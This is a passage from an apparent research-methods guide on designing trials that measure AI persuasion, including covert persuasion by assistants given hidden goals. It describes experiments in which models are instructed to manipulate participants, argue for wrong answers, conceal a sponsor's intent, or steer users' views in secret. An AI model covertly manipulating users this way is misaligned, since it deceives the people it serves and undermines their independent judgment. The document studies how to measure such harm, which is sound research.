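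The constraint caused the 4.2-point fall mentioned above and left a difference of 0.0 points between the AI and the coached debaters (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), so either side could still have a small lead. Conversations had about as many turns with the constraint (6.4 on average) as without it (6.5).

This pair of arms shows that pace and length together matter a great deal, but not which matters more, because the researchers changed both at once. As a result, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants enjoyed the conversation less. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the lead. The ratings fit this explanation, since participants marked the constrained AI down most heavily on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Two more arms, one with long but slow messages and one with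 short but instant messages, would separate the effects of speed and length.

### A control that also persuades

Google DeepMind's nine studies used the same three-arm design across three subject areas and three countries. About a third of the participants in each subject area were in each arm. For the two AI arms, Akbulut and colleagues used the two system prompts already described. The *explicit steering* prompt instructed the model to manipulate participants, while the *non-explicit steering* prompt only gave it a goal. Control participants turned over one-sided information cards and had no conversation.

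The public policy cards contained six arguments for the same side. For finance and health, three cards contained arguments for one option and three contained arguments against its rival. The researchers chose the favoured side at random.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. A belief flipped if the person started on the side of the scale's midpoint opposite the promoted view and then crossed over. A belief strengthened if the person started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They compared the arms using odds ratios. On public policy, beliefs flipped for 174 people in the card arm and did not for 379, which gives odds of 0.46. With non-explicit steering, beliefs flipped for 232 people and did not for 276, for odds of 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio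 of 1.83, where 1 would mean no difference.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratios against cards (non-explicit, explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83, 2.10 |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05, 3.44 |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79, 1.42 |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39, 1.46 |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53, 4.76 |
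| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73, 1.04 |

On policy and finance, both AI arms beat the cards on both measures. On health, explicit steering flipped more people than the cards did, but non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs.

With explicit steering, the AI flipped 55% of the people it could have flipped on health and about 49% on policy. The odds ratios make it look much less persuasive on health than on policy, largely because the baseline cards did so well on health. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that a more effective baseline could partly explain the differences between topics. They suggest that people may have trusted the health cards more because the cards looked like reviews from a focus group.

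When the control also persuades, the difference between arms is

AI − cards = (AI − nothing) − (cards − nothing)

If the AI moves people by ten points and the control arm's cards move them by seven, the measured effect is three points. More convincing cards would shrink that effect even if the AI stayed the same. The nine studies had no arm that received nothing, so the AI's effect and the cards' effect can't be calculated separately. The 46% who switched after reading the health cards may include many people who had no firm preference between two invented supplements and would have switched anyway.

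One-sided cards are a reasonable control for testing whether a chatbot is worse than the slanted material people would otherwise read. This is similar to the comparison in Google's safety framework with a world without generative AI. But measuring the chatbot's total effect on people's views requires another arm, with balanced cards or no cards.

### Arguing both ways

If an AI only argues for true or popular positions, its persuasiveness is hard to distinguish from the strength of its case. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) addressed this by randomly assigning persuaders to argue for the right or wrong answer to each quiz question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were assigned to argue for.

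| Arm | Correct when persuader argued for right answer | Correct when persuader argued for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

When Claude recommended the correct answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time. That figure would be easy to misread without the control arm, in which people took the quiz alone and got 70.2% right. Most of the quiz takers would have chosen the correct answer without any help.

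Switching sides from question to question made Claude less persuasive over time. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point of that lead with each further question, while the humans' success stayed level. The decline was concentrated in the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had firmly rejected one of its wrong answers followed its advice less afterwards, apparently because they had learned that it was unreliable. In a trial lasting weeks, participants would notice if an assistant supported a policy on Monday and opposed it on Thursday, so researchers should randomly choose one side per person and keep to it.

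According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the voter experiment in *Nature* randomly assigned each of more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. A trial like this can do without a neutral arm, but then it can't separate the effects of the two sides. Suppose average support for a policy ends at 60 among people who heard the case for it and 52 among people who heard the case against. The eight-point gap is the sum of two effects, which might be four points each, or eight points from the case for the policy and none from the case against. If a neutral arm ended at 54, the case for the policy would have raised support by six points and the case against would have lowered it by two.

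Scoring answers in the direction the AI was pushing, as in the moral-values experiments, combines both sides in one estimate. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses the participant's answer unchanged if the AI tried to increase belief, and 100 minus the answer if it tried to reduce it. The statistical model also includes a term for direction. This is necessary because if average support starts at 60, the reversed scores start at 40, so the two groups would look different before the AI said anything.

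### Several topics and several models

A trial on one topic cannot separate the AI's effect from the topic's. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policies, so a trial on a single policy could have found either figure. Researchers can estimate an average across topics if they assign topics at random and include the topic in their analysis, but that average still depends on how they chose the topics. The debaters in the 2026 experiments voted for the ten policies they expected to argue most persuasively, and the effects might be smaller for policies with weaker cases. The 2025 experiments used 707 issues, so it is much less likely that a few unusual ones drove the result.

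The exact model can also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points, respectively. The version mattered more than most of the persuasion strategies the team tried, so a report that names only "GPT-4o" leaves out an important detail. But *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports no significant differences between the five models to which participants in its book-shopping experiments were randomly assigned.

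Researchers also have to randomise people between the models they want to compare. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 in a second study and compared it with the human persuaders from the first. Its overall success did not differ significantly from theirs, but participants in the two studies may have differed, so the result is weaker evidence about DeepSeek than the first study is about Claude.

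The treatment includes both the model and its instructions. In the 2025 experiments, models moved opinions by 8.3 points when told only to be persuasive and by 10.6 points when told to focus on facts and evidence.

### What participants can guess

Blinding means keeping participants from knowing which arm they are in. A drug trial can do this with a placebo that looks exactly like the drug, but participants can tell whether an AI is openly arguing for a tax or talking about gardening. Those who have just heard arguments for the tax can also guess why the next question is about taxes. This guess can produce a demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want.

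Trials can still hide some things from participants. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Liu and colleagues told theirs that it could be either, and that its advice might or might not help. Covert persuasion is easier to blind than overt persuasion because the user sees the same assistant in both arms. It stays blinded only while the assistant is subtle, however, and subtlety can make it less persuasive. In the book-shopping experiments, the share of people choosing a sponsored title fell from 61.2% to 40.7% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. Arms that warn people or disclose the AI's aim, as in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), deliberately give up some of the blinding.

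Researchers can check how well the blinding held by asking participants what they noticed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants described in their own words what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve, before the researchers revealed its hidden incentive. Researchers need to ask the control arm the same question, because some people will suspect an assistant that has no hidden incentive. In the book-shopping experiments, a few participants reported bias even when the books were promoted only through their order, and the titles they named were sponsored not much more often than expected by chance.

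Asking participants whether they thought their partner was human can make them suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues never asked, because most participants took part in several conversations and the question might have changed how they treated the later ones. In a trial lasting weeks, the question has to come at the end, after participants have answered all the others.

### The arms of the example trial

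The example trial (invented, as before) has four arms, and everyone in it uses the same underlying assistant for six weeks:

- ordinary assistant;
- assistant with a hidden goal, whose secret instruction is to favour one side of the policy question when a suitable opportunity arises;
- ordinary assistant plus one overt conversation in week six, in which the AI openly argues for that side;
- ordinary assistant plus one overt conversation each week, six in all.

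| Contrast | What it isolates | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal against ordinary | The effect of the hidden instruction across everyone assigned to it | How often the assistant found an opportunity, and how well it used it |
| One overt conversation against ordinary | One open attempt to persuade, on top of ordinary use | The arguments, and the extra attention to the topic |
| Weekly overt conversations against ordinary | The whole six-week open campaign | The arguments, the attention, and repetition |
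| Weekly against one overt conversation | Five earlier conversations | The number of conversations, and their spread over time |
| Hidden goal against either overt arm | No single cause | Secrecy, amount of argument, timing, and who raised the topic |

The trial's main claim depends on the first contrast. Any slant the ordinary assistant already has is present in both arms, so it should largely cancel out. However, the difference between the arms can include side effects of the instruction. For example, if the instruction makes the assistant's answers worse, people may use the assistant less.

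The claim is about a hidden instruction, so the two overt arms may look like a luxury. Their main use is to help explain a small result. If the hidden goal changes nothing, the assistant may have failed to persuade anyone, but it is also possible that nobody's view on this question can be moved, or that the survey is too crude to pick up the movement. A clear effect from the overt conversations would rule out the last two explanations. (Laboratory scientists call this a positive control.)

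Both overt arms have a conversation in week six, so the latest arguments are equally fresh for both when participants take a survey at the end of that week. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a more recent conversation for the effect of a more persuasive one. The ordinary arm has no scheduled conversations. Adding a weekly chat about an unrelated subject would make it a better control for the overt arms, but the hidden-goal comparison needs an arm that reflects ordinary use, and the chat would make this one less representative.

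These four arms can't support a comparison between hidden and open persuasion, which is the one people will most want to make. An assistant with a hidden goal might mention the policy twice in six weeks, while the weekly conversations are entirely about it. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require a fifth arm in which the assistant has the same goal and the same opportunities, but users know about the goal.

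Participants in all three persuasive arms receive arguments for the same side of a single question. This keeps the number of participants manageable, but the researchers cannot tell whether the assistant would do as well arguing for the other side or on other questions.

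## Delivering and recording weeks of interaction

In a one-off experiment, researchers know almost exactly what each participant received, because everyone has a conversation on the assigned topic. When treatment lasts for weeks, researchers need records to know what each participant received, because people assigned the same assistant may use it very differently. One person with a hidden-goal assistant might hear six arguments for the policy, while another might only ask it about cooking.

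### What researchers no longer control

Participants decide how much to use the assistant, but researchers can set a minimum. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers required participants to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and sent them daily reminders. A minimum keeps people using the assistant, but some of their conversations happen only because the trial requires them.

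The topic may also never come up. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* used book-shopping experiments in which everyone came to choose a book, so the chatbot always had a chance to promote one. An assistant with a hidden goal on tax policy has to wait until a conversation touches on tax. Researchers can make such openings more likely by picking a policy question close to what people already ask about, such as energy bills rather than fishing quotas. They could also set tasks that touch on the policy, but then they would no longer learn how often it arises naturally.

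A live product can change during a trial. The Princeton team that audited ChatGPT's election answers repeated the audit about a week after the midterms, with 167 users from the same five states. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited an official voting-information source, and none did afterwards, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers after the election, up from 2 of 576 before. The team had put some questions into the past tense, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a persuasion trial that used the live product in those weeks could have given its early and late participants noticeably different treatments.

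Finally, participants use other chatbots, and might ask one whether a claim from the trial's assistant is true. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, for 14 days in one arm and one day in the other. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and logged violations, but it couldn't detect AI use on phones. Blocking is questionable in a persuasion trial because people outside the trial are free to get a second opinion. Asking participants about their other AI use is usually enough.

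### The eight-week field experiment

The existing study closest to the example trial is the preregistered field experiment on covert political persuasion that Kalla published in November 2026. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three arms:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally;
- an unmodified chatbot;
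- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation in which the AI argued openly.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 pp |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 pp |

One overt conversation therefore changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had an SD of 25 points, the overt effect would be nine points and the covert effect less than one. Nine points is similar to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for single conversations in 2025, so the covert effect can't be small because people were unwilling to change their minds about the policy.

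Assuming three equal arms and no dropout, a simple comparison of two arms would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.085 SD, so the covert effect could lie between −0.05 and 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow that range, and dropout would widen it. On these assumptions, the result is compatible with no covert effect, but not with one close to the size of the overt effect.

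The covert chatbot argued against each person's own view. Extreme answers usually drift towards the middle, and this would look like success for the chatbot unless researchers also scored the unmodified arm as movement away from each person's initial view. The result applies only to changing opponents' minds, whereas an operator promoting a single policy would talk to supporters and undecided people as well.

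The overt conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its arguments were more recent than most of what the covert arm had heard. This probably widened the gap somewhat.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. The average effect of 0.034 SD could be small because the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue, as this explanation implies, or because it argued often but had little effect. To tell which happened, a trial needs to record how often the topic came up and how the chatbot handled it.

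### Other long designs and their comparison groups

| Trial | Contact | Groups compared | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla | Eight weeks of use | Covert persuasion, none, and one overt conversation | The effect of persuasion |
| Talk2AI | Four weekly sessions | Four models, all of which challenged the participant | Differences between models |
| MIT and OpenAI | 28 days, at least five minutes a day | Three kinds of topic and three ways of talking | The effects of topic and of voice |
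| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks of weekday chats | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots | The effect of the chatbot's manner |

Of these, only Kalla's experiment has an arm designed to show what happens without persuasion. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, which wasn't about persuasion, researchers assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, and to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. All nine combinations used ChatGPT, so the trial can show whether voice makes a difference but not how a month with ChatGPT compares with a month without it.

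In Talk2AI, the Italian study with four weekly sessions, Carrillo and colleagues fixed nearly everything that Kalla left to the participants. Each session lasted ten exchanges. The first message had to contain at least 50 words, and on-screen prompts encouraged people to challenge the AI. The platform also added hidden instructions to participants' messages, telling the model first to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, and later to answer in about 100 words and never let the user change the subject. Everyone in the final dataset therefore completed 40 exchanges on their assigned topic.

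The instructions gave the models no side to argue for. Participants then rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion, but not in which direction. Someone who became more worried about climate change could give the same answer as someone who became less worried.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed the same conversations. Participants' conviction in their initial arguments mostly stayed close to its starting level, and trust in language models was the strongest predictor of self-reported opinion change. The study's design doesn't support a claim as strong as the title. People who trust language models might report more influence after any pleasant chat, and an active control, such as a chat on an unrelated topic, would have tested this.

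The stable convictions are just as hard to interpret. Writing out the same position every week might make people surer of it, in which case stable conviction could mean that the AI was offsetting that increase. The researchers also first asked about conviction after the first conversation, so they would have missed any drop during it. The best record of what participants thought beforehand is their opening message, which researchers could still code.

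### Measuring dose

Dose is how much of the treatment a participant received. Over several weeks, researchers can measure it in at least four ways.

| Measure | How to count it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Runs of messages with no gap longer than, say, 30 minutes | Whether the topic came up |
| Minutes | Time between the first and last message of each session, minus long pauses | What the person did with that time |
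| On-topic turns | Exchanges in which the user or the AI mentions the policy | Whether the AI argued or merely answered |
| Claims made | Separate checkable statements the AI makes in favour of its side | Influence through emphasis, tone or omission |

Different measures of dose can give very different results. A participant might use an assistant for nine hours over six weeks and hear six claims in favour of the policy. That is 60 times the dose of a nine-minute overt conversation if dose is measured in minutes, but about a sixth of it if dose is measured in claims, because the AI made about 37 claims per conversation when it competed with the coached debaters.

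For overt persuasion, claims are probably the most informative of the four, because Hackenburg and colleagues attributed much of the AI's lead over the debaters to them. A covert assistant might have more effect by leaving out the arguments against a policy, and a count of claims would not record those omissions.

Even "turn" needs a definition. The Talk2AI dataset paper counts a message and its reply as one turn and reports 30,800 turns in its 3,080 conversations, while the companion analysis counts them separately and reports over 60,000.

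### The effect among people who met the persuasion

The intention-to-treat effect compares all participants by assigned group, including those who never raised the topic. It is the right measure of an instruction's effect across all of an assistant's users. Researchers may also want to know how much the assistant influenced the people it tried to persuade.

Suppose that a share *p* of the treatment arm was exposed, meaning that the assistant argued for the policy at least once. The average effect across the whole arm is

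intention-to-treat effect = *p* × effect among the exposed + (1 − *p*) × effect among the unexposed

If the instruction does nothing to people who never meet the persuasion, the last term is zero, so

effect among the exposed = intention-to-treat effect / *p*

In an invented trial, each arm has 1,000 people, 40% of whom raise the topic. The assistant argues for the policy whenever they do. The figures are mean support for the policy at the end of the trial.

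| | People who raise the topic (40%) | People who don't (60%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 56 | 46 | 50.0 |
| Assistant with a hidden goal | 59 | 46 | 51.2 |
| Difference | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |

The intention-to-treat effect is 1.2 points, and 1.2 / 0.4 gives the three-point effect among the exposed.

The division depends on several assumptions:

- Random assignment must have worked, so that both arms contain similar shares of people who would raise the topic.
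- The instruction must affect views only through the exposure that researchers counted. If it also makes the assistant subtly worse at everything, and annoyed users turn against whatever it seems to favour, the unexposed are affected too.
- Participants mustn't pass the arguments on to one another.
- The ordinary assistant must not deliver the same persuasion.

Researchers can relax the last assumption. If the ordinary assistant also argues for the policy with some users, they divide by the difference between the two arms' shares of users who encountered the persuasion. With shares of 40% and 10%, the estimate becomes 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 points. This estimate applies to people who encountered the persuasion only because of the instruction, and it assumes that the instruction never prevented anyone from encountering the persuasion.

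In all these cases, the findings apply to people who raise the topic themselves. People who never mention taxes to a chatbot might react differently if it brought them up.

How to interpret Kalla's overall covert effect of 0.034 SD depends on the share of users the chatbot argued with. If that share were, hypothetically, 10%, the formula would give an effect of 0.34 SD among those users, nearly as large as that of the overt conversation. Covert persuasion would then be powerful but rare, and an assistant that found more openings to argue could be a serious threat. If the chatbot had argued with everyone, the effect among those exposed would also be 0.034 SD, which would mean that covert persuasion was weak.

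Dividing by 0.4 adds no evidence, however. If answers have an SD of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval around the invented 1.2-point effect runs from about −1.0 to 3.4. The division widens the interval to between −2.5 and 8.5, so researchers still can't distinguish the effect from zero.

The abstinence experiment shows how the assumptions can fail. After two weeks, the estimated difference in loneliness between the arms was −0.10, and iProfesional reports that 81% of the treated participants who finished had complied. Dividing −0.10 by 0.81 would give −0.12, but the original estimate is easier to defend. Someone who broke the rules twice probably still gave up AI for most of the fortnight, so the effect on people who didn't fully comply is unlikely to be zero. The compliance rate also leaves out participants who quit.

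### Why heavy and light users make a bad comparison

Simply comparing participants who heard many arguments with those who heard few can overstate the effect of persuasion. In the invented trial, people who encountered the persuasion ended up at 59 and the rest of their arm at 46. Only three points of that 13-point gap were due to the persuasion. The other ten were there from the start, because people who already liked the policy were more likely to talk about it.

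The bias can also be in the opposite direction. People who find an argument convincing may ask for more of it, while those who find it irritating may change the subject or stop using the assistant. Heavy exposure is then partly a result of persuasion. Adjusting for age, politics and initial opinion helps only to the extent that these characteristics explain who keeps talking.

Limiting an analysis to people who received the full treatment has the same weakness. The Talk2AI dataset contains only participants who completed all four sessions, and they may have been unusually patient with the AI. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) includes an analysis limited to participants who passed checks on how they perceived the chatbot. This can be a useful sensitivity test, but the participants who pass may differ between arms.

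If a trial has an ordinary-assistant arm, its transcripts show who raised the topic in both arms, so researchers can do better by directly comparing the people who raised it in each. In the invented trial, this gives 59 − 56 = 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points instead of the 2.8 that comes from dividing. The comparison is fair only if the hidden instruction doesn't affect who raises the topic. Researchers must therefore define an opening by the user's first relevant message, before the assistant has mentioned the policy. If the assistant steers people towards the subject, researchers have to go back to the formula.

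To learn whether more persuasion has a larger effect, researchers should randomise how much each participant receives. The example trial does this by assigning some participants to one overt conversation and others to six.

### Checking what the assistant delivered

Fidelity is how closely the treatment participants received matches the planned one. If researchers don't check fidelity, a null result could mean either that covert persuasion doesn't work or that the software never attempted it.

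The model should stay the same throughout the trial. Many companies let developers request a dated version that doesn't change, and researchers should record its full name to avoid ambiguity. For example, the Talk2AI dataset paper lists Mistral Large as one of the four models, but the companion analysis lists Mistral 8b, a much smaller one, so readers can't tell which of them about a quarter of the participants talked to. If a company withdraws a version midway, researchers should switch every arm at the same time. This keeps the comparison between arms fair, although the result becomes an average over two models.

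Researchers should also save every instruction exactly as the model received it. In Talk2AI, the model was instructed to keep users on the subject. That instruction probably shaped the conversations more than anything else, but a log of participants' screens would not have included it.

Researchers should count refusals separately. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed several models to argue for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Researchers who measured only belief change could have mistaken these refusals for weak persuasion. Refusals are part of the result when a trial tests a deployed product, but when it tests capability, they mean that the researchers failed to deliver the treatment.

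A pilot can catch many of these problems. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* describes validating the chatbots before the experiment, asking participants what stance they thought the chatbot took, and checking for data lost to technical failures. In a covert trial, the question about stance has to come last.

Coding the transcripts is the most laborious check. Coders who don't know which arm a participant was in record whether the participant gave the assistant a chance to argue for its side, and whether the assistant argued for it.

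| | Assistant argued for its side | Assistant did not |
|---|---|---|
| User gave an opening | Persuasion as planned | Missed chance or refusal |
| User gave no opening | Intrusion, which may reveal the hidden goal | Ordinary use |

Coding the ordinary arm as well shows how often an assistant with no hidden goal appears to promote the policy. Some of those cases will be coders' mistakes, and others will reflect a real slant in the model.

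Six weeks of chats from thousands of people are too much for human coders, so a language model will have to code most of them, and the results will depend on the software. In their companion analysis, Carrillo and colleagues found logical fallacies in 17% of participants' messages and 14.5% of the AI's. They used one model to translate the Italian into English and another to classify it, with cut-offs that varied by type of fallacy. Different cut-offs would have produced different percentages. Human coders should check a random sample, including messages in which the software found no fallacies.

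The sample should also cover more than one topic. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports tags for persuaders' strategies in each conversation. Content-based strategies varied strongly between questions, while social strategies and deception barely varied. A coding scheme that works well on one policy may therefore miss arguments about another.

One simple check is to flag any session in which the same text appears at least three times, which could mean that the participant wasn't trying or that the model had got stuck. Carrillo and colleagues did this. They also print one participant's answer to a question about what they now thought about climate change. It is a textbook definition followed by a bulleted list of causes, and it looks very much like pasted text, possibly from a chatbot.

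### Six weeks in the example trial

In the example trial, which is invented and has illustrative settings, participants use the assistant for six weeks through the trial's own website and phone app. The researchers ask them to use it as they would any other assistant, with no minimum amount of use. Anyone who goes a week without using it gets a reminder that mentions no topic. All four arms use the same version of the model, identified by its date.

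Memory is on in every arm, but it starts empty and draws only on conversations within the trial. Many people use assistants that remember them, and an assistant with a hidden goal may persuade more effectively if it knows something about the user. Turning memory off would, however, simplify the logs. Memory can affect answers even without a hidden goal. In the post-election audit, CITP Blog again reports a small effect of memory on the slant of ChatGPT's answers (0.16 SD).

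The overt conversations take place in a separate window that neither reads from this memory nor adds to it. Otherwise, the ordinary assistant might bring up last week's argument about the policy during an unrelated task, such as writing a shopping list, and participants in the overt arms would receive unplanned persuasion.

| Log | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every message, with the time and the arm | To count sessions, minutes and on-topic turns |
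| Model version, full instructions and settings for every reply | To show that only the planned differences separated the arms |
| Contents of the memory each week | To see what the assistant knew about the user |
| Refusals, errors and repeated replies | To separate failed delivery from failed persuasion |
| Openings and attempts, coded in the same way in all arms | To calculate the share exposed |
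| Start and end of each overt conversation | To show who completed one, and how many |
| A weekly question about use of other chatbots | To detect outside influence without naming the policy |

A participant counts as exposed if the assistant makes at least one claim for its side after the participant gives it an opening. The researchers fix this definition before the trial starts, because a looser one would count more participants as exposed and so shrink the estimated effect among exposed participants.

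The researchers should also run a short pilot with the ordinary assistant to see how often people mention the policy. The trial's claim is about an average shift of at least 2.5 points across everyone assigned to the hidden goal, whether or not they encounter the persuasion. If 40% of them encounter it, those people would have to shift by an average of 6.25 points. If only 5% do, they would have to shift by an average of 50 points, and the researchers should pick another policy.

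## Measuring beliefs, certainty and behaviour

The logs of a six-week trial record what the assistant told people but not whether they believed it. To find out, researchers have to ask participants questions or give them a decision to make. They can choose from six main kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it captures | How it fails | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement from 0 to 100 | How far someone is for or against something | One person's 70 is another's 85, and the same person's answer wobbles | For most attitudes |
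| Stated probability | How likely someone thinks a factual claim is | Some people say 50% when they mean "no idea" | When researchers know whether the claim is true |
| Certainty | How firmly someone holds an answer | It can rise after any discussion of the topic | Alongside another measure |
| Multi-item index | What several related answers have in common | Unrelated items average into a meaningless number | For a primary outcome |
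| Switching sides | Whether someone crossed the midpoint | A move from 49 to 51 counts, but one from 5 to 45 doesn't | When the real decision has two options, as in a referendum |
| Choice with real stakes | What someone does when it costs them something | Few people may act, whatever they think | When the feared harm is a change in behaviour |

### One question or several

Someone who has never thought about a tax and someone torn between strong arguments may both rate their support at 50 out of 100, but a question about certainty can distinguish them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 British and American adults ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some arms, the model had a hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests",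 and their confidence in that rating. Both ratings used sliders from 0 to 100, which pick up smaller shifts than a few labelled options.

A single answer also contains a good deal of chance, and averaging several questions about the same policy removes some of it. If the chance part of each answer has an SD of *s*, and these parts are independent, then

SD of the chance part of an average of *k* answers = *s* / √*k*

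Suppose people's settled views have an SD of 22.9 points and the random error in any one answer has an SD of 20. One question gives a total SD of √(22.9² + 20²) ≈ 30, while the average of four gives √(22.9² + 10²) ≈ 25. A 2.5-point shift is 0.08 SD on the single question and 0.10 SD on the four-question average. A trial using the single question would need about 50% more participants to detect it.

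The gain is smaller if the items share an error. For example, some people agree with almost anything, so researchers should word some items against the policy and score them in reverse. They should also keep beliefs and attitudes in separate indices, because the two can change independently and an average would hide which one had changed.

The share of participants who switch sides is easier to understand than a shift in points. In the 2026 experiments on AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. But this measure depends heavily on how many people start near the midpoint. A five-point shift moves someone who starts at 47 past the midpoint, but not someone who starts at 30.

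### What an average shift can hide

The table shows three invented patterns that produce the same average in an arm whose final answers would otherwise have had an SD of 25.

| What happens | Average shift | Share moving at least 20 points towards the AI's side | SD of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 2.5 points | 2.5 | 0% | 25.0 |
| 10% move 25 points, and the rest stay put | 2.5 | 10% | 26.1 |
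| 30% move 20 points towards the AI's side, 35% move 10 points away, and the rest stay put | 2.5 | 30% | 27.8 |

(The standard deviations are calculated on the assumption that a person's shift doesn't depend on where they started.) If persuading just one overseer is enough to cause the feared harm, large shifts in a tenth of people are far more worrying than a tiny shift in everyone.

As with averages, researchers must compare the share of participants who shifted a lot in each arm. If 15% of the treatment arm and 9% of the control arm moved at least 20 points towards the AI's side, persuasion increased that share by a net six percentage points. Researchers can also compare the spread of final answers, though a spread of 25 is hard to distinguish from one of 26.

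Ignoring the direction of change is even worse, because random movement can then look like influence. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, people's answers moved by nearly 16 points on average, up or down. But the changes had a median near zero and an SD of about 22, and random changes with that SD would average about 17.6 points in size if they followed a bell curve centred on zero.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found signs that people fall into two distinct groups. They sorted 84 people who had talked to a persuasive GPT-5 into two clusters by how their answers changed. The 44 people in one cluster moved an average of about 4 points out of 100 in the AI's direction, and the 40 in the other moved about 44. The overall average of 23 points is typical of neither cluster. However, the 84 people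 may really lie along a continuum, because the clustering method always produces as many groups as researchers request, and Moore and colleagues say that the total amount of movement largely drove the division.

### Choices with real stakes

In Google DeepMind's nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues followed the belief questions with two behavioural tasks in each subject area, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other involving money. In policy, participants could sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a civic group. In finance, they could ask to see a professional adviser and invest an extra bonus in the plan they had just drawn up. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. The civic groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants didn't learn this until the debriefing.

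The table gives the share of each arm that took each action, calculated from the raw counts.

| Task | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratios against cards (non-explicit, explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25, 1.34 |
| Policy: donate | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Finance: see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16, 1.20 |
| Finance: invest the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38, 1.52 |
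| Health: see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05, 1.07 |
| Health: pay for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02, 1.16 |

Both AI arms differed significantly from the cards on the petition and the investment, and neither did on any other task. Although the donation result was not significant, its odds ratio with non-explicit steering was the same as the petition's. The donation estimate is less precise because so few people donated.

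The design of a task affects what it measures. The petition always matched the participant's own final view, and Akbulut and colleagues counted signatures on the AI's side. Suppose 70% of people sign any petition they agree with. If the AI raises the share of people on its side from 50% to 57%, signatures for that side rise from 35% to about 40%, even though nobody has become more willing to act. In the finance task, participants could invest in a plan that went against the AI's advice, so the task measures confidence in the plan as much as agreement with the AI.

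In the fundraising study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 participants talked with a human canvasser, a persuasive AI or a neutral chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

| Persuader | Rise in donations over neutral chat (pp of the £1 bonus) | 95% confidence interval |
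|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| AI's lead | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

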